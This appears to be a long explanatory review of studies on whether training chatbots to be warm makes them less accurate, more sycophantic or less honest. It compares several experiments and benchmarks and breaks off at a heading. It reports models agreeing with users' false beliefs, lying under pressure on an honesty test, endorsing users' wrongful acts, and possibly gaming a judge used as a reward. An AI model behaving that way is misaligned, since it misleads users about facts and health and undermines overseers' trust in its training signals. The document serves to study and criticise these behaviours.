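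The real replies were often subtler than the flat-Earth example. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, an Oxford Internet Institute press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), gives two examples. A warm model told a user who thought Hitler had escaped to Argentina that many people believe this and that declassified documents support the idea. When asked whether the Moon landings were real, a warm model said that opinions differ. The second reply contains no false statement, but it presents an established fact as an open question. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's web page about the study, gives a third example that could do more direct harm. When asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, a warm model might answer that coughing can sometimes provide relief.

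### Where "10 to 30" comes from

The paper's abstract reports an increase in errors of "+10 to +30 percentage points", although the average on plain questions is 7.43 and no question set averages as much as 10. The range seems to describe the worse conditions. The preprint lists results for 90 combinations of model and condition, averaged over the question sets. Errors rose by 10 points or more in about a third of them, nearly all involving Mistral Small or Qwen. The largest increase was 27.5 points, for Qwen when a sad user stated a false belief. GPT-4o's increases were about 2 to 8 points.

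The publicity also confused percentages with percentage points. The press release by Rocher and colleagues says that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate" and that the warmer chatbots made between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes. Another version of the release, the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want*, uses percentage points, as the paper does.

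The effect is clearest when stated as extra errors per 100 questions. Warm models made about 7 more on plain questions, and up to about 28 more in the worst combination of model and message. In that worst case, Qwen's share of correct answers fell from 76.8 to 49.3 per cent. This is a drop of 27.5 percentage points, or a 36 per cent fall in correct answers, and the number of mistakes more than doubled. "Between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes" is too low even for plain questions, where Ibrahim and colleagues report an average relative increase of 60.3 per cent.

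### Damage, length and refusals

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to the style it teaches. To check for this, the researchers tested the models on multiple-choice general knowledge questions (MMLU), maths problems (GSM8K) and harmful requests that they should refuse (AdvBench). The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama 8B's score on MMLU fell from 63.8 to 55.2 per cent.

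That exception supports the researchers' view that general damage isn't the cause. Llama 8B had almost no increase in errors on plain questions, while Mistral Small, which had the largest increase, scored 70.5 per cent on MMLU both before and after training. But multiple-choice tests leave little room for a warm style, so a developer who relied on them could easily miss errors that the style produces and release the warm models.

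Reply length explains little of the gap in accuracy. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters compared with 877, and shorter replies were slightly more likely to be wrong. The error rate was 0.32 points higher for every 100 characters fewer, so the 143-character difference accounts for only about half a point. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found a 6.99-point increase in errors.

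Refusals might account for a little more. The researchers excluded them, except on the disinformation questions, where refusing counted as correct. In the preprint, the original Llama 70B declined 633 of 14,000 medical prompts, while its warm version declined 50. Llama 8B shows a similar drop. If the original models tended to decline questions they would have got wrong, excluding those questions made them look more accurate. But even if the original Llama 70B would have got every declined question wrong, counting them would have added less than 5 points to its error rate on medical questions. Refusals also can't explain the results for Mistral Small or Qwen, which rarely declined medical questions in either version.

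### Training on cold replies

A more direct test is to train models on the same conversations in a different style. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o, using replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79 per cent of comparisons.

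According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If rewriting the original replies to be warmer had introduced false statements, many of them would probably have remained in the cold replies, yet the models trained on them stayed accurate. Errors in the rewritten training data are therefore unlikely to explain the warm models' mistakes.

However, cold training also changes a model's style, and that change may itself improve accuracy. Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions rose from 78.3 to 85.4 per cent after cold training. The difference between warm and cold models may therefore overstate how much warmth reduces accuracy. The researchers also had to use a lower learning rate for GPT-4o's cold training because the model became unstable, so it changed less with each training step. They did not train a cold version of Mistral Small, the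 model with the largest increase in errors on plain questions.

The paper did not test a model trained on the same conversations with their tone unchanged, a comparison that *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* later added. Without that comparison, the University of Oxford's statement that warmth itself is the cause goes further than the paper, which says that "warmth-related changes" probably drive the drop in accuracy and acknowledges that the two styles may differ in other ways.

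### Asking for warmth instead of training it

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested Llama 70B, Qwen and GPT-4o without warmth training, using a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) to tell them to be warm. The researchers found similar losses of accuracy, but these were smaller and less consistent.

The preprint reports that the warm prompt raised Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78.1 to 82.5 per cent, whereas training had lowered it. With the prompt, the model lost accuracy mainly when the user expressed a false belief along with sadness or anger, and then by less than 4 points on average. Qwen lost about 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user stated a false belief.

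Instructing a model to be warm therefore doesn't always make it less accurate, and the same model can respond differently to prompting and to training. Both models did worse when the user was sad and mistaken, so that combination seems the most important to test, whether a developer uses prompting or training.

### Why might warmth cost accuracy?

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that models learn from human writing, in which people who want to seem kind often soften bad news, tell white lies or avoid contradicting a friend. A model may come to associate a warm tone with this behaviour, so that training it to be warmer also strengthens the behaviour. This could happen even if the rewritten replies contained no false statements.

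The second explanation is that warmth training could amplify a habit the model may have learned earlier, when developers trained it on human preferences. If raters reward a warm answer over a correct one, the model learns to put the relationship ahead of accuracy when the two conflict.

The experiment doesn't test either explanation. One way to separate them would be to give the same warmth training to a model trained on human text but not yet on human preferences. If that model also began to make more errors, preference training could not be the only cause. The researchers suggest that developers might avoid the problem by rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or by using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

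### Accuracy, honesty and users

The experiment measured whether the models answered correctly and whether they went along with false beliefs. It did not measure honesty in the strict sense, which requires evidence of what a model believes. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* explains that the MASK benchmark tests honesty by first eliciting a model's beliefs and then checking whether the model contradicts them under pressure. Ibrahim and colleagues took their disinformation questions from MASK but graded the answers only for accuracy.

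Some of the warm models' errors may well be dishonest. A model might answer that the Earth is round when asked plainly, then agree with a sad user that it is flat. But the models' replies included some randomness, so a single changed answer could be chance. The user's statement could also have changed what the model treated as true. Researchers could test for dishonesty by asking a warm model each plain question several times, keeping only the questions it reliably gets right, and then adding the sadness and the false belief. Errors on plain questions are harder to interpret, because training may have removed the fact from the model or led the model to soften it.

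The researchers are unsure how large the effect would be in products. They trained the models on everyday conversations, and training on more intimate ones, as companion apps might, could make the effect larger. It could also be smaller, because commercial developers may have better training methods and users may rarely combine personal feelings with a factual question in one message. The questions in all four test sets have clear answers, unlike most requests for personal advice, but the researchers mention early evidence that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving such advice.

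No users took part in the accuracy tests, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would have believed the wrong answers or whether the warmth would have comforted someone who was sad. Ibrahim said in an interview (Dolan, 2026, *Training AI chatbots to be warm and empathetic makes them less factually*) she did not think the lesson was "warmth is bad". She advised users not to treat a warmer answer as more accurate.

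## Is warmth itself the cause, and can a model be both warm and accurate?

When a model makes more mistakes after training on warm replies, the cause may be the warmth or the training itself. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to separate the two by training some models on cold replies, but they never trained one on the same conversations in their original tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. Their models often got worse without any added warmth, and they argue that earlier work blamed tone for harm that came from the data.

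### The same chats in three tones

Shi and colleagues prepared three versions of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations, about ten times as many conversations as Ibrahim and colleagues used. The "no-tone" version kept ChatGPT's original replies. For the warm version, a language model rewrote every reply using the instructions from the earlier study. The adaptive version matched the tone to the request: direct for facts, maths and code, firm for correcting a user's mistake, professional for refusals and for medical, legal or financial questions, and warm for personal troubles.

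They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size on each version, with identical settings. The trained models and the originals took 11 tests with 6,716 questions in all, covering maths, logic, code, facts, medicine, honesty, sycophancy, safety and counselling. These are the percentages of correct answers on four of the tests:

| Test | Model | Original | No-tone | Warm | Adaptive |
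|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | Llama | 39 | 25 | 41 | 30 |
| | Qwen | 83 | 84 | 80 | 91 |
| | DeepSeek | 82 | 55 | 59 | 65 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | Llama | 74 | 65 | 65 | 68 |
| | Qwen | 82 | 73 | 76 | 75 |
| | DeepSeek | 73 | 70 | 71 | 71 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Llama | 66 | 64 | 60 | 59 |
| | Qwen | 54 | 49 | 45 | 49 |
| | DeepSeek | 49 | 35 | 44 | 37 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | Llama | 59 | 57 | 56 | 61 |
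| | Qwen | 66 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
| | DeepSeek | 68 | 58 | 59 | 58 |

Llama's TruthfulQA score fell by 9 points after warm training, but the no-tone model's score fell by the same amount, which suggests that warmth didn't cause the drop. Across the three models and all the tests except counselling, the warm version beat the no-tone version in 16 comparisons, lost in 11 and tied in 3. On TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, the average difference between them was less than 1.5 points.

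Llama's maths scores look even worse for the no-tone data, but they are harder to interpret. Llama was supposed to answer with just a number, so its score may depend on whether it works through the steps anyway. Instructing the untrained Llama to be warm raised its score from 39 to 65 per cent, and Shi and colleagues suspect that the long instructions helped it organise its reasoning. The fall from 39 to 25 may also reflect a change in how Llama wrote its answers. Ibrahim and colleagues let their models write out the steps and found little change on the same test.

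Warmth looks most harmful on TriviaQA, where the warm versions of Llama and Qwen each scored 4 points below the no-tone versions. However, DeepSeek's warm version scored 9 points above its no-tone version. With 500 questions, chance could easily produce a 4-point gap. TriviaQA also requires an exact match, so a chatty paraphrase of the right answer can count as wrong.

### Did the models come across as more empathetic?

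The comparison is meaningful only if warm training worked. On CounselBench, a set of mental-health questions, GPT-4o rated the warm Llama's replies 4.28 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.47 for the original and 3.25 for the no-tone version. DeepSeek's rating rose from 3.55 to 4.49, but Qwen's rose only from 3.95 to 4.00.

Shi and colleagues also trained four empathy scorers on about 45,000 texts, putting all the ratings on one scale from 0 to 1. But writers of news essays had rated their own feelings, outsiders had rated conversation turns, and users had rated chatbot replies, so a scorer trained on all of these has no single definition of empathy to learn.

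To check the scorers, they had people rate replies from 1 to 5, with three to five ratings per reply, and tested whether each scorer put pairs of replies in the same order. Agreement depended on how obvious the difference was:

| Scorer | Empathetic reply or a cold one of similar length | Empathetic reply or a short neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 99% |
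| Best of the new scorers on similar-length pairs | 61% | 91% |
| SocioT | 51% | 12% |

(The researchers counted near-ties as disagreements in the first column, so 50 per cent is not quite the level of chance.)

SocioT, the warmth measure in the earlier study, did badly because it tends to give short texts higher scores. This casts less doubt on that study than it seems to, because SocioT uses only 300 characters of a text. Most replies in the study were longer than that, so SocioT scored the same amount of text from each of them.

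Gemini, GPT-4o and the four new scorers then rated the trained models. The warm version came first in 17 of 18 comparisons with the original and adaptive versions. Some of the scorers are weak, but given their ratings and the counselling results together, the warm models probably were warmer.

### Measuring honesty with MASK

One of the 11 tests measures honesty instead of accuracy. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's own belief and aims to make someone else accept it. Each of their examples concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 per cent. The test has three steps:

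1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to say something false, such as a request for a misleading press statement.
2. It answers neutral questions about the same fact. The main question comes three times, and yes-or-no facts get two indirect questions as well. If the answers conflict, the model has no clear belief on the matter.
3. Another language model works out which version of the fact each answer supports. A program then compares the answer under pressure with the belief.

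The honesty score is 1 minus the proportion of lies. Refusing, dodging the question or having no clear belief doesn't count as lying. Accuracy is a separate score that compares the model's belief with the truth.

Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power scored higher on accuracy but, if anything, lower on honesty. GPT-4o lied in 44.5 per cent of examples. The researchers also labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automated ones 86.4 per cent of the time.

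Shi and colleagues used 125 examples, apparently from the same disinformation set as the earlier study. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) says this category tests whether a model willingly produces misinformation when asked. In one example, the user wants a persuasive article claiming that the Moon landing was a hoax. Their score, "honesty@1", is based on one attempt under pressure. Inspect Evals' *MASK* describes a stricter setting, in which one lie in several attempts counts against the model.

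A model can therefore score higher on this set by refusing more requests, without being more likely to tell a grieving user an unwelcome truth.

### Lower honesty after warm training

Besides the ShareGPT data, Shi and colleagues built a "task-aligned" training set of 4,803 examples, with prompts from ten sources similar to the tests. GPT-4o answered every prompt once in the warm style and once in a tone chosen for its source. The table shows MASK honesty, in per cent, after training on each dataset:

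| Training data | Model | Original | No-tone | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | Llama | 50 | 34 | 42 | 70 |
| | Qwen | 31 | 63 | 65 | 68 |
| | DeepSeek | 68 | 42 | 57 | 72 |
| Task-aligned | Llama | 50 | – | 27 | 42 |
| | Qwen | 31 | – | 22 | 51 |
| | DeepSeek | 68 | – | 55 | 62 |

Warm training on the task-aligned data made all three models less honest. With only 125 examples, chance could produce differences of up to about 12 points. Qwen's loss of 9 points is therefore weak evidence, but Llama's loss of 23 is unlikely to be due to chance.

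There is no task-aligned no-tone model, though, so the data rather than the warmth could have caused these losses. Shi and colleagues criticise the earlier study for the same gap. The adaptive models are a partial control because they learned from the same prompts. The warm model was less honest than the adaptive one in all six comparisons, by 3 to 29 points.

This is the paper's best evidence that tone matters, but the adaptive training changed more than tone. It also included professional refusals and firm corrections of users' mistakes, and either could make a model less likely to write a hoax article. On the ShareGPT data, however, the no-tone versions were less honest than the warm ones for every model.

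### Why do the two controls disagree?

The no-tone models suggest that the training process itself reduces accuracy. The earlier study suggested otherwise, because its models trained on cold replies mostly stayed as accurate as before. The two controls differ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results.

One difference is who wrote the replies. The no-tone models imitated an older ChatGPT, while GPT-4o had rewritten both the warm and cold replies in the earlier study. A language model, presumably GPT-4o, had also rewritten Shi's warm replies. If the rewriting corrected mistakes or made explanations clearer, it could have hidden some of the harm from warmth. A better control would use replies that the same model had rewritten in a neutral tone. The adaptive replies come closest, and the warm and adaptive models differed by only about a point on average on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA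 and MedQA, so the change of writer probably doesn't hide a large loss of knowledge.

Shi and colleagues also trained their models more heavily than the earlier study did. They used about five times as many conversations in total, even counting both of the earlier study's passes through its data, and twice the learning rate that study used for its four open models. Heavier training gives a model more chance to lose abilities it had before, which may explain why multiple-choice scores fell in Shi and colleagues' study but stayed level for four of the five models in the earlier one.

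The format of the questions probably matters most. The earlier study mainly used free-text answers to measure accuracy, and in those a model can hedge, soften a correction or agree with the user. Shi and colleagues had models choose between two answers on TruthfulQA and pick from a list on MedQA. Their test prompt may also have suppressed warmth. On ten of the 11 tests, the original Llama's scores match its scores under a "minimal" prompt that forbids emotional language, and the trained models may have received the same prompt.

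Llama 3.1 8B is the only model in both studies, and its results on plain questions hardly conflict. In the earlier study, its errors rose substantially only when the user was sad or mistaken. Mistral Small and Qwen2.5 32B lost much more accuracy on plain questions than Llama did, but neither study trained them on replies in the original tone.

Shi's sycophancy test doesn't fill this gap. It describes a user and their views on philosophy, language research or politics, then asks the model a multiple-choice question. Most of these questions have no agreed answer, whereas the earlier study used beliefs that were false. The original Llama also sided with the user 96 per cent of the time, so training could hardly make it more sycophantic.

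The no-tone results therefore weaken the case that warmth makes models forget facts. They do little to undermine the finding about sad and mistaken users, because Shi and colleagues never tested the no-tone models on messages from such users. The cold models remain the best control for that finding.

### Factual questions from emotional users

Shi and colleagues did test some models with emotional users, in a benchmark called EMOFACT. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their tests and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate statement before or after each, which produced 13,312 new versions. A happy user might mention a new job before asking for help with a maths problem. They tested the original, warm and adaptive versions of Llama and DeepSeek, using the models trained on task-aligned data.

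Warm training did not make these models noticeably more sensitive to emotion. The added statements lowered Llama's TriviaQA score by 4 points for the original model, 5 for the warm one and 3 for the adaptive one. TruthfulQA scores hardly changed for the original or warm models. This conflicts with the earlier study, where sadness greatly widened the gap for Llama 8B, but the two studies used different training data and answer formats.

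Accuracy on medical reasoning fell more, particularly in the *original* Llama, where it dropped from 43 to 29 per cent on average, and to 17 per cent when the emotional statement came after the question. Sometimes the model directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. That may be a sensible response to a user who has just expressed despair, though the test counts it as an error.

The emotional statements also raised honesty scores on MASK in all six versions, by 5 to 24 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotion makes models respond more carefully. A simpler explanation is that a model that responds to the user's distress doesn't write the hoax article, and so doesn't lie. Desperate statements, which were the most likely to prompt concern for the user, raised Llama's honesty score the most.

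### Warmth without fine-tuning

If the training data were the whole explanation, a model that had only been told to be warm should stay accurate. Shi and colleagues tested eight system prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. Four ranged from minimal to extreme warmth, one repeated the earlier study's warm instructions, and three limited when or how the model could be warm. Three of the eight are shown here:

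| Measure | Llama: minimal | Llama: warm | Llama: accuracy first | GPT-4o-mini: minimal | GPT-4o-mini: warm | GPT-4o-mini: accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66% | 69% | 68% | 73% | 62% | 73% |
| TruthfulQA | 74% | 58% | 80% | 82% | 81% | 85% |
| MedQA | 55% | 43% | 59% | 76% | 73% | 77% |
| MASK honesty | 50% | 38% | 85% | 12% | 44% | 66% |
| Did not side with the user | 4% | 5% | 23% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
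| Counselling empathy (1 to 5) | 3.47 | 4.67 | 3.78 | 3.67 | 4.34 | 3.79 |

With the warm prompt, Llama scored 16 points lower on TruthfulQA and 12 lower on MedQA, and GPT-4o-mini scored 11 lower on TriviaQA. Some of these losses may come from chatty answers that didn't fit the required format. Format is less likely to explain Llama's drop from 43 to 22 per cent on a separate medical reasoning test, because GPT-4o judged whether the final answer was right.

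No fine-tuning took place, so these losses can't come from the ShareGPT data. They are hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's abstract that "Warmth is not the root cause, the distribution shift is." A distribution shift is a mismatch between the training data and the tests. The results do support the paper's more guarded conclusion, which attributes "much of the degradation" after ShareGPT training to the shift and calls warmth neither uniformly beneficial nor harmful.

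*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) provides separate evidence from models that played characters. In nine of 13 models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic. Yet models were generally less sycophantic when playing a character than when playing none. Someone who compared only an agreeable character with the ordinary model could wrongly conclude that agreeableness was harmless, which is the reverse of the mistake Shi and colleagues warn about.

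### Matching the tone to the task

The adaptive models were meant to be warm when it helps and direct when it doesn't. They were more honest than the uniformly warm models, but lost much of the warmth. The training called for warmth on counselling questions, yet after ShareGPT training their empathy scores on those questions were 3.36 for Llama, 3.16 for Qwen and 3.32 for DeepSeek, all below the original models' scores.

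Training on the task-aligned data worked somewhat better. On counselling, the adaptive Llama and DeepSeek scored 0.10 and 0.03 points above the originals, but Qwen scored 0.26 below. The share of answers that sided with the user fell from 96.3 to 90.4 per cent for Llama and by less than 2 percentage points for the other two, so it stayed above 90 per cent for all three.

Shi and colleagues say that using task-aligned data reduced the damage elsewhere. Warm training on it left Llama's and DeepSeek's TruthfulQA and TriviaQA scores unchanged, for example, whereas warm training on the ShareGPT data had lowered them. But the new dataset was less than a third of the size, GPT-4o wrote all the replies, and several sources were the practice sections of the tests themselves. Any of these differences could have limited the damage, so it isn't clear that matching the subject matter helped.

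Choosing a tone by source is also crude. In one message, a user may describe a frightening diagnosis, ask a factual question and state a false belief. That user needs comfort, precision and a correction, and a model that has learned to pick one tone may meet only one of these needs.

### Prompts that put accuracy first

Telling the models to put accuracy before warmth worked better in some respects. With this prompt, both models matched or beat their minimal-prompt scores on TruthfulQA and MedQA, and their honesty rose sharply. They scored a little higher on counselling than with the minimal prompt but much lower than with the warm one, so the prompt preserved accuracy mainly by removing most of the extra warmth.

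*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) examined this trade-off in much newer models. A simulated user presses the model over five messages, for example by insisting without evidence that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. An LLM judge then scores the conversation separately for sycophancy and for how well the model acknowledged the user's experience. A model can thus say that the colleague's motives are unproven and still recognise the user's frustration. There are 390 scenarios for sycophancy and 110 for acknowledgement.

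With an ordinary prompt, eight models failed on sycophancy in 26 to 64 per cent of scenarios. A prompt that prioritised accuracy greatly reduced these failures, but all eight failed more often to acknowledge the user properly, significantly so for five. The researchers then wrote a third prompt that asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, and tested it on four of the models. Two of them show the pattern:

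| Model | Prompt | Sycophancy failures | Acknowledgement failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| | Accuracy | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| | Both | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| | Accuracy | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| | Both | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

The balanced prompt cut sycophancy by about half or more in all four models, and the models were no colder than with the ordinary prompt. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can become less sycophantic without losing warmth. The accuracy prompt still produced the least sycophancy, so some of the trade-off remained.

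Pulipaka and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned the balanced prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The judge's scores agreed moderately well with human labels on new conversations (weighted kappas of 0.63 for sycophancy and 0.66 for acknowledgement), but no real users took part. Many scenarios also concern judgement or advice, so fewer sycophancy failures do not necessarily mean that the model gets more facts right.

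### Joint rewards and warm disagreement

Ibrahim and colleagues proposed rewarding warmth and accuracy together. Shi and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a version of PERM's empathy reward. For the reward's quality term, a judge considers accuracy, among other things, but doesn't compare the reply with a known answer. The model's empathy score on the counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its TriviaQA score fell from 35 to 29 per cent and its MASK honesty score from 26 to 20 per cent.

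Maths and TruthfulQA scores did not change, and with only 125 examples, the fall in honesty could be due to chance. The result also comes from a single training run, with no comparison run that left out the empathy reward. Still, it suggests that a general request to consider accuracy is too weak. A reward that checks facts against reference answers might work better, but this experiment didn't test one.

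Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using the *FIGS* judge as the reward instead, because a model trained that way could learn to meet the rules as the judge applies them without becoming more honest or supportive.

The other proposal was to train on examples of warm but honest disagreement. Shi's task-aligned data contain 703 prompts aimed at sycophancy, but the adaptive replies to them are firm rather than warm. For the warm version, GPT-4o answered the same prompts like a close friend, with no instruction to correct the user. Training on those replies left Llama and Qwen as sycophantic as before. Neither version tests what a model would learn from warm corrections such as "You must keep wondering whether antibiotics would have saved him. They wouldn't have, because influenza is a virus."

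Experiments on models' internal activity give some reason to think that such training could succeed. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) describes shifting this activity along directions associated with particular behaviours. Shifting it along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed how often the model accepted a user's false claims but hardly changed how often it agreed with true ones. Shifting it along the direction for praise had no measurable effect on either kind of agreement. Praise is only one part of warmth, but a model that can flatter users more without agreeing with them more might also be able to comfort someone while telling them they are wrong.

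## Do empathy ratings reward agreement as well as understanding?

Readers may rate a reply as more understanding partly because it takes the user's side. A model trained on those ratings would then learn to side with users. The model may be able to comfort people while telling them they are wrong, but training won't encourage this unless readers rate such replies highly.

### Accepting a feeling, endorsing an act

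Therapists use the word "validation" for accepting a person's feelings. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that it means recognising what is valid in someone's experience without endorsing every conclusion they draw from it. For example, saying "That sounds painful" accepts a feeling, but saying "You were right to do it" endorses an act, and saying "He did it to hurt you" endorses a belief about someone else's motives. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to chatbots. Its scoring rules count "it makes sense that you'd feel frustrated" as validation and "They clearly don't respect you" as endorsement, because the second states another person's attitude as fact.

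A model can also affirm users while contradicting what they say. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told "You did what's right for you".

Take the daughter who barred her brother from the funeral for reaching the hospital late, and suppose she doesn't know what delayed him. She tells a chatbot that she is exhausted and furious, and asks whether she did the right thing. It could reply in four ways:

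| | Endorses the ban | Questions the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "You must be worn out, and so angry with him. You were right to keep him away." | "You must be worn out, and so angry with him. But you don't know why he was late, and it may not be fair to shut him out." |
| Cold | "You were right to keep him away." | "You don't know why he was late. It may not be fair to shut him out." |

One rater might score empathy from 1 to 5 by considering only whether a reply recognises the woman's feelings, giving both warm replies 4 and both cold ones 1. A second rater might do the same but add a point when a reply takes the woman's side, giving 5 to the warm reply that endorses the ban and 4 to the one that questions it. Both raters can tell warm from cold. The first rater's scores don't show which warm reply gives better advice, but the second rater's scores favour the one that endorses the ban.

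A small share of raters like her is enough to affect training. If one in ten added the point for endorsement, a large panel would give the endorsing warm reply an average of 4.1 and the other warm reply 4.0. Preference optimisation usually records only which reply scored higher, so the endorsing reply would win this pair, and similar replies would win theirs.

Neither rater is wrong, since the daughter herself may feel better understood by someone who sees the quarrel as she does. The score becomes a problem when a developer uses it as a target.

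### Do readers see agreement as empathy?

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) found that readers who saw more agreement in a chatbot also tended to see more empathy. Each participant in their two main studies (291 and 295 people) read one conversation between a user and a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user's view. Participants then rated the chatbot on 16 statements about sycophancy, eight of which make up the final scale, and on a separate 12-item empathy questionnaire.

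| Part of the scale | What the statements describe | Correlation with empathy (two studies) | Correlation with trust (two studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supporting the user's view, not disagreeing, not questioning assumptions | 0.34, 0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | Excessive flattery, eagerness to please, seeking the user's favour | 0.09, −0.06 | −0.26, −0.34 |
| Excitement | Enthusiasm for the conversation and for the user | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.25 |
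| Whole scale | | 0.32, 0.24 | −0.08, −0.11 |

The correlations for the whole scale are hard to interpret because enthusiasm raises the sycophancy score but may also be part of good listening. The result for agreement is more informative. Agreement accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in perceived empathy, while flattery accounted for almost none. Training on such ratings would therefore be more likely to increase agreement than flattery.

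These correlations don't show that agreement made the chatbot seem empathetic. A chatbot told to challenge people may also write less warmly, and a reader who likes a chatbot may rate it higher on everything. The statements also don't measure whether the agreement was deserved, despite the label "uncritical".

Another problem is that raters may have little chance to reward kind disagreement because they rarely see it. In an earlier study in the same paper, 291 participants read conversations about stress with chatbots that had been given various instructions about empathy, or none. The chatbots disagreed with users so rarely that the researchers had to drop both statements about disagreement from the analysis.

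LLM judges may be worse than people at separating these qualities. On the five-point excitement items, people rated the sycophantic chatbot about 0.4 points higher than the challenging one. Three LLM judges rated it about 2 points higher when scoring the larger collection from which those conversations came. The judges' overall impression of sycophancy may have influenced all their answers. Most of the recent training methods use empathy scores from LLM judges, so the same problem could affect what models learn.

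### How often do models take the user's side?

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on prompts where users described something they had done or might do. An LLM judge decided whether each reply explicitly affirmed the action.

| Prompts | Number | Reported result for models | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | "48% more than humans" | 39% affirmed |
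| Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 51% affirmed | 0% affirmed |
| Statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | 6,560 | 47% affirmed | – |

The paper's headline figure is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which almost certainly means 49 percentage points. The three results in the table average 49, and one of them, 51, can't be a relative increase because the human rate for those posts was zero. On this reading, the result of 48 for advice means that models affirmed the user in about 87 per cent of the replies that took a side, compared with 39 per cent for people. If the 48 were a relative increase, the models' rate would be only about 58 per cent.

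The human rate is zero because the researchers selected posts where the community had ruled against the poster. The rates also leave out replies that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the action. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 advice replies did either. But the measure also misses tacit approval, such as helping the daughter write to tell her brother to stay away.

The models all date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones still have the problem to some degree. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models such as GPT-6 Astra gave in to simulated users in at least a quarter of scenarios.

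### What endorsement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one.

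| Experiment | Participants | Feeling "in the right" | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, tone varied | 804 | +2.07 (62%) | −1.34 (28%) |
| Imagined dilemma, stated source varied | 801 | +1.55 (43%) | −1.04 (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The percentages are relative to the group that got critical replies. The experiments had no group without advice, so part of the difference in how people viewed the conflict may come from criticism making them doubt themselves. The effects were smaller in the live chats, where participants knew the whole story and had presumably already formed an opinion.

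The first experiment closely resembles the daughter's four replies because it varied tone (warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like) as well as endorsement. Tone had no significant effect on whether people felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends, so making a sycophantic model sound less friendly would probably not solve the problem.

People nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that participants rated the quality of these replies 0.64 points higher for an imagined dilemma and 0.46 points higher in live chats. Participants in the live chats also trusted the sycophantic model about 0.3 points more and were about 0.5 points more willing to use it again. These ratings don't measure empathy, but developers use similar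 preferences to train models.

The result for trust conflicts with Rehani and colleagues' finding that readers trusted an agreeable chatbot no more than a challenging one. Those readers were outsiders, whereas participants in the other experiments judged a reply to their own situation, real or imagined. Rehani and colleagues suggest that recipients may notice sycophancy less than outsiders do, because agreement seems natural to people who think they are right. If so, outsiders' ratings may understate how much agreement raises a recipient's rating of empathy. The chatbots also differed between the experiments, so a direct test would have recipients and outsiders rate the same replies.

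The earlier version also reports that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. This may partly explain why they reduced the wish to make amends. Raters can check for this directly, for example by noting whether a reply to the daughter considers why her brother was late.

### Can a reply comfort without endorsing?

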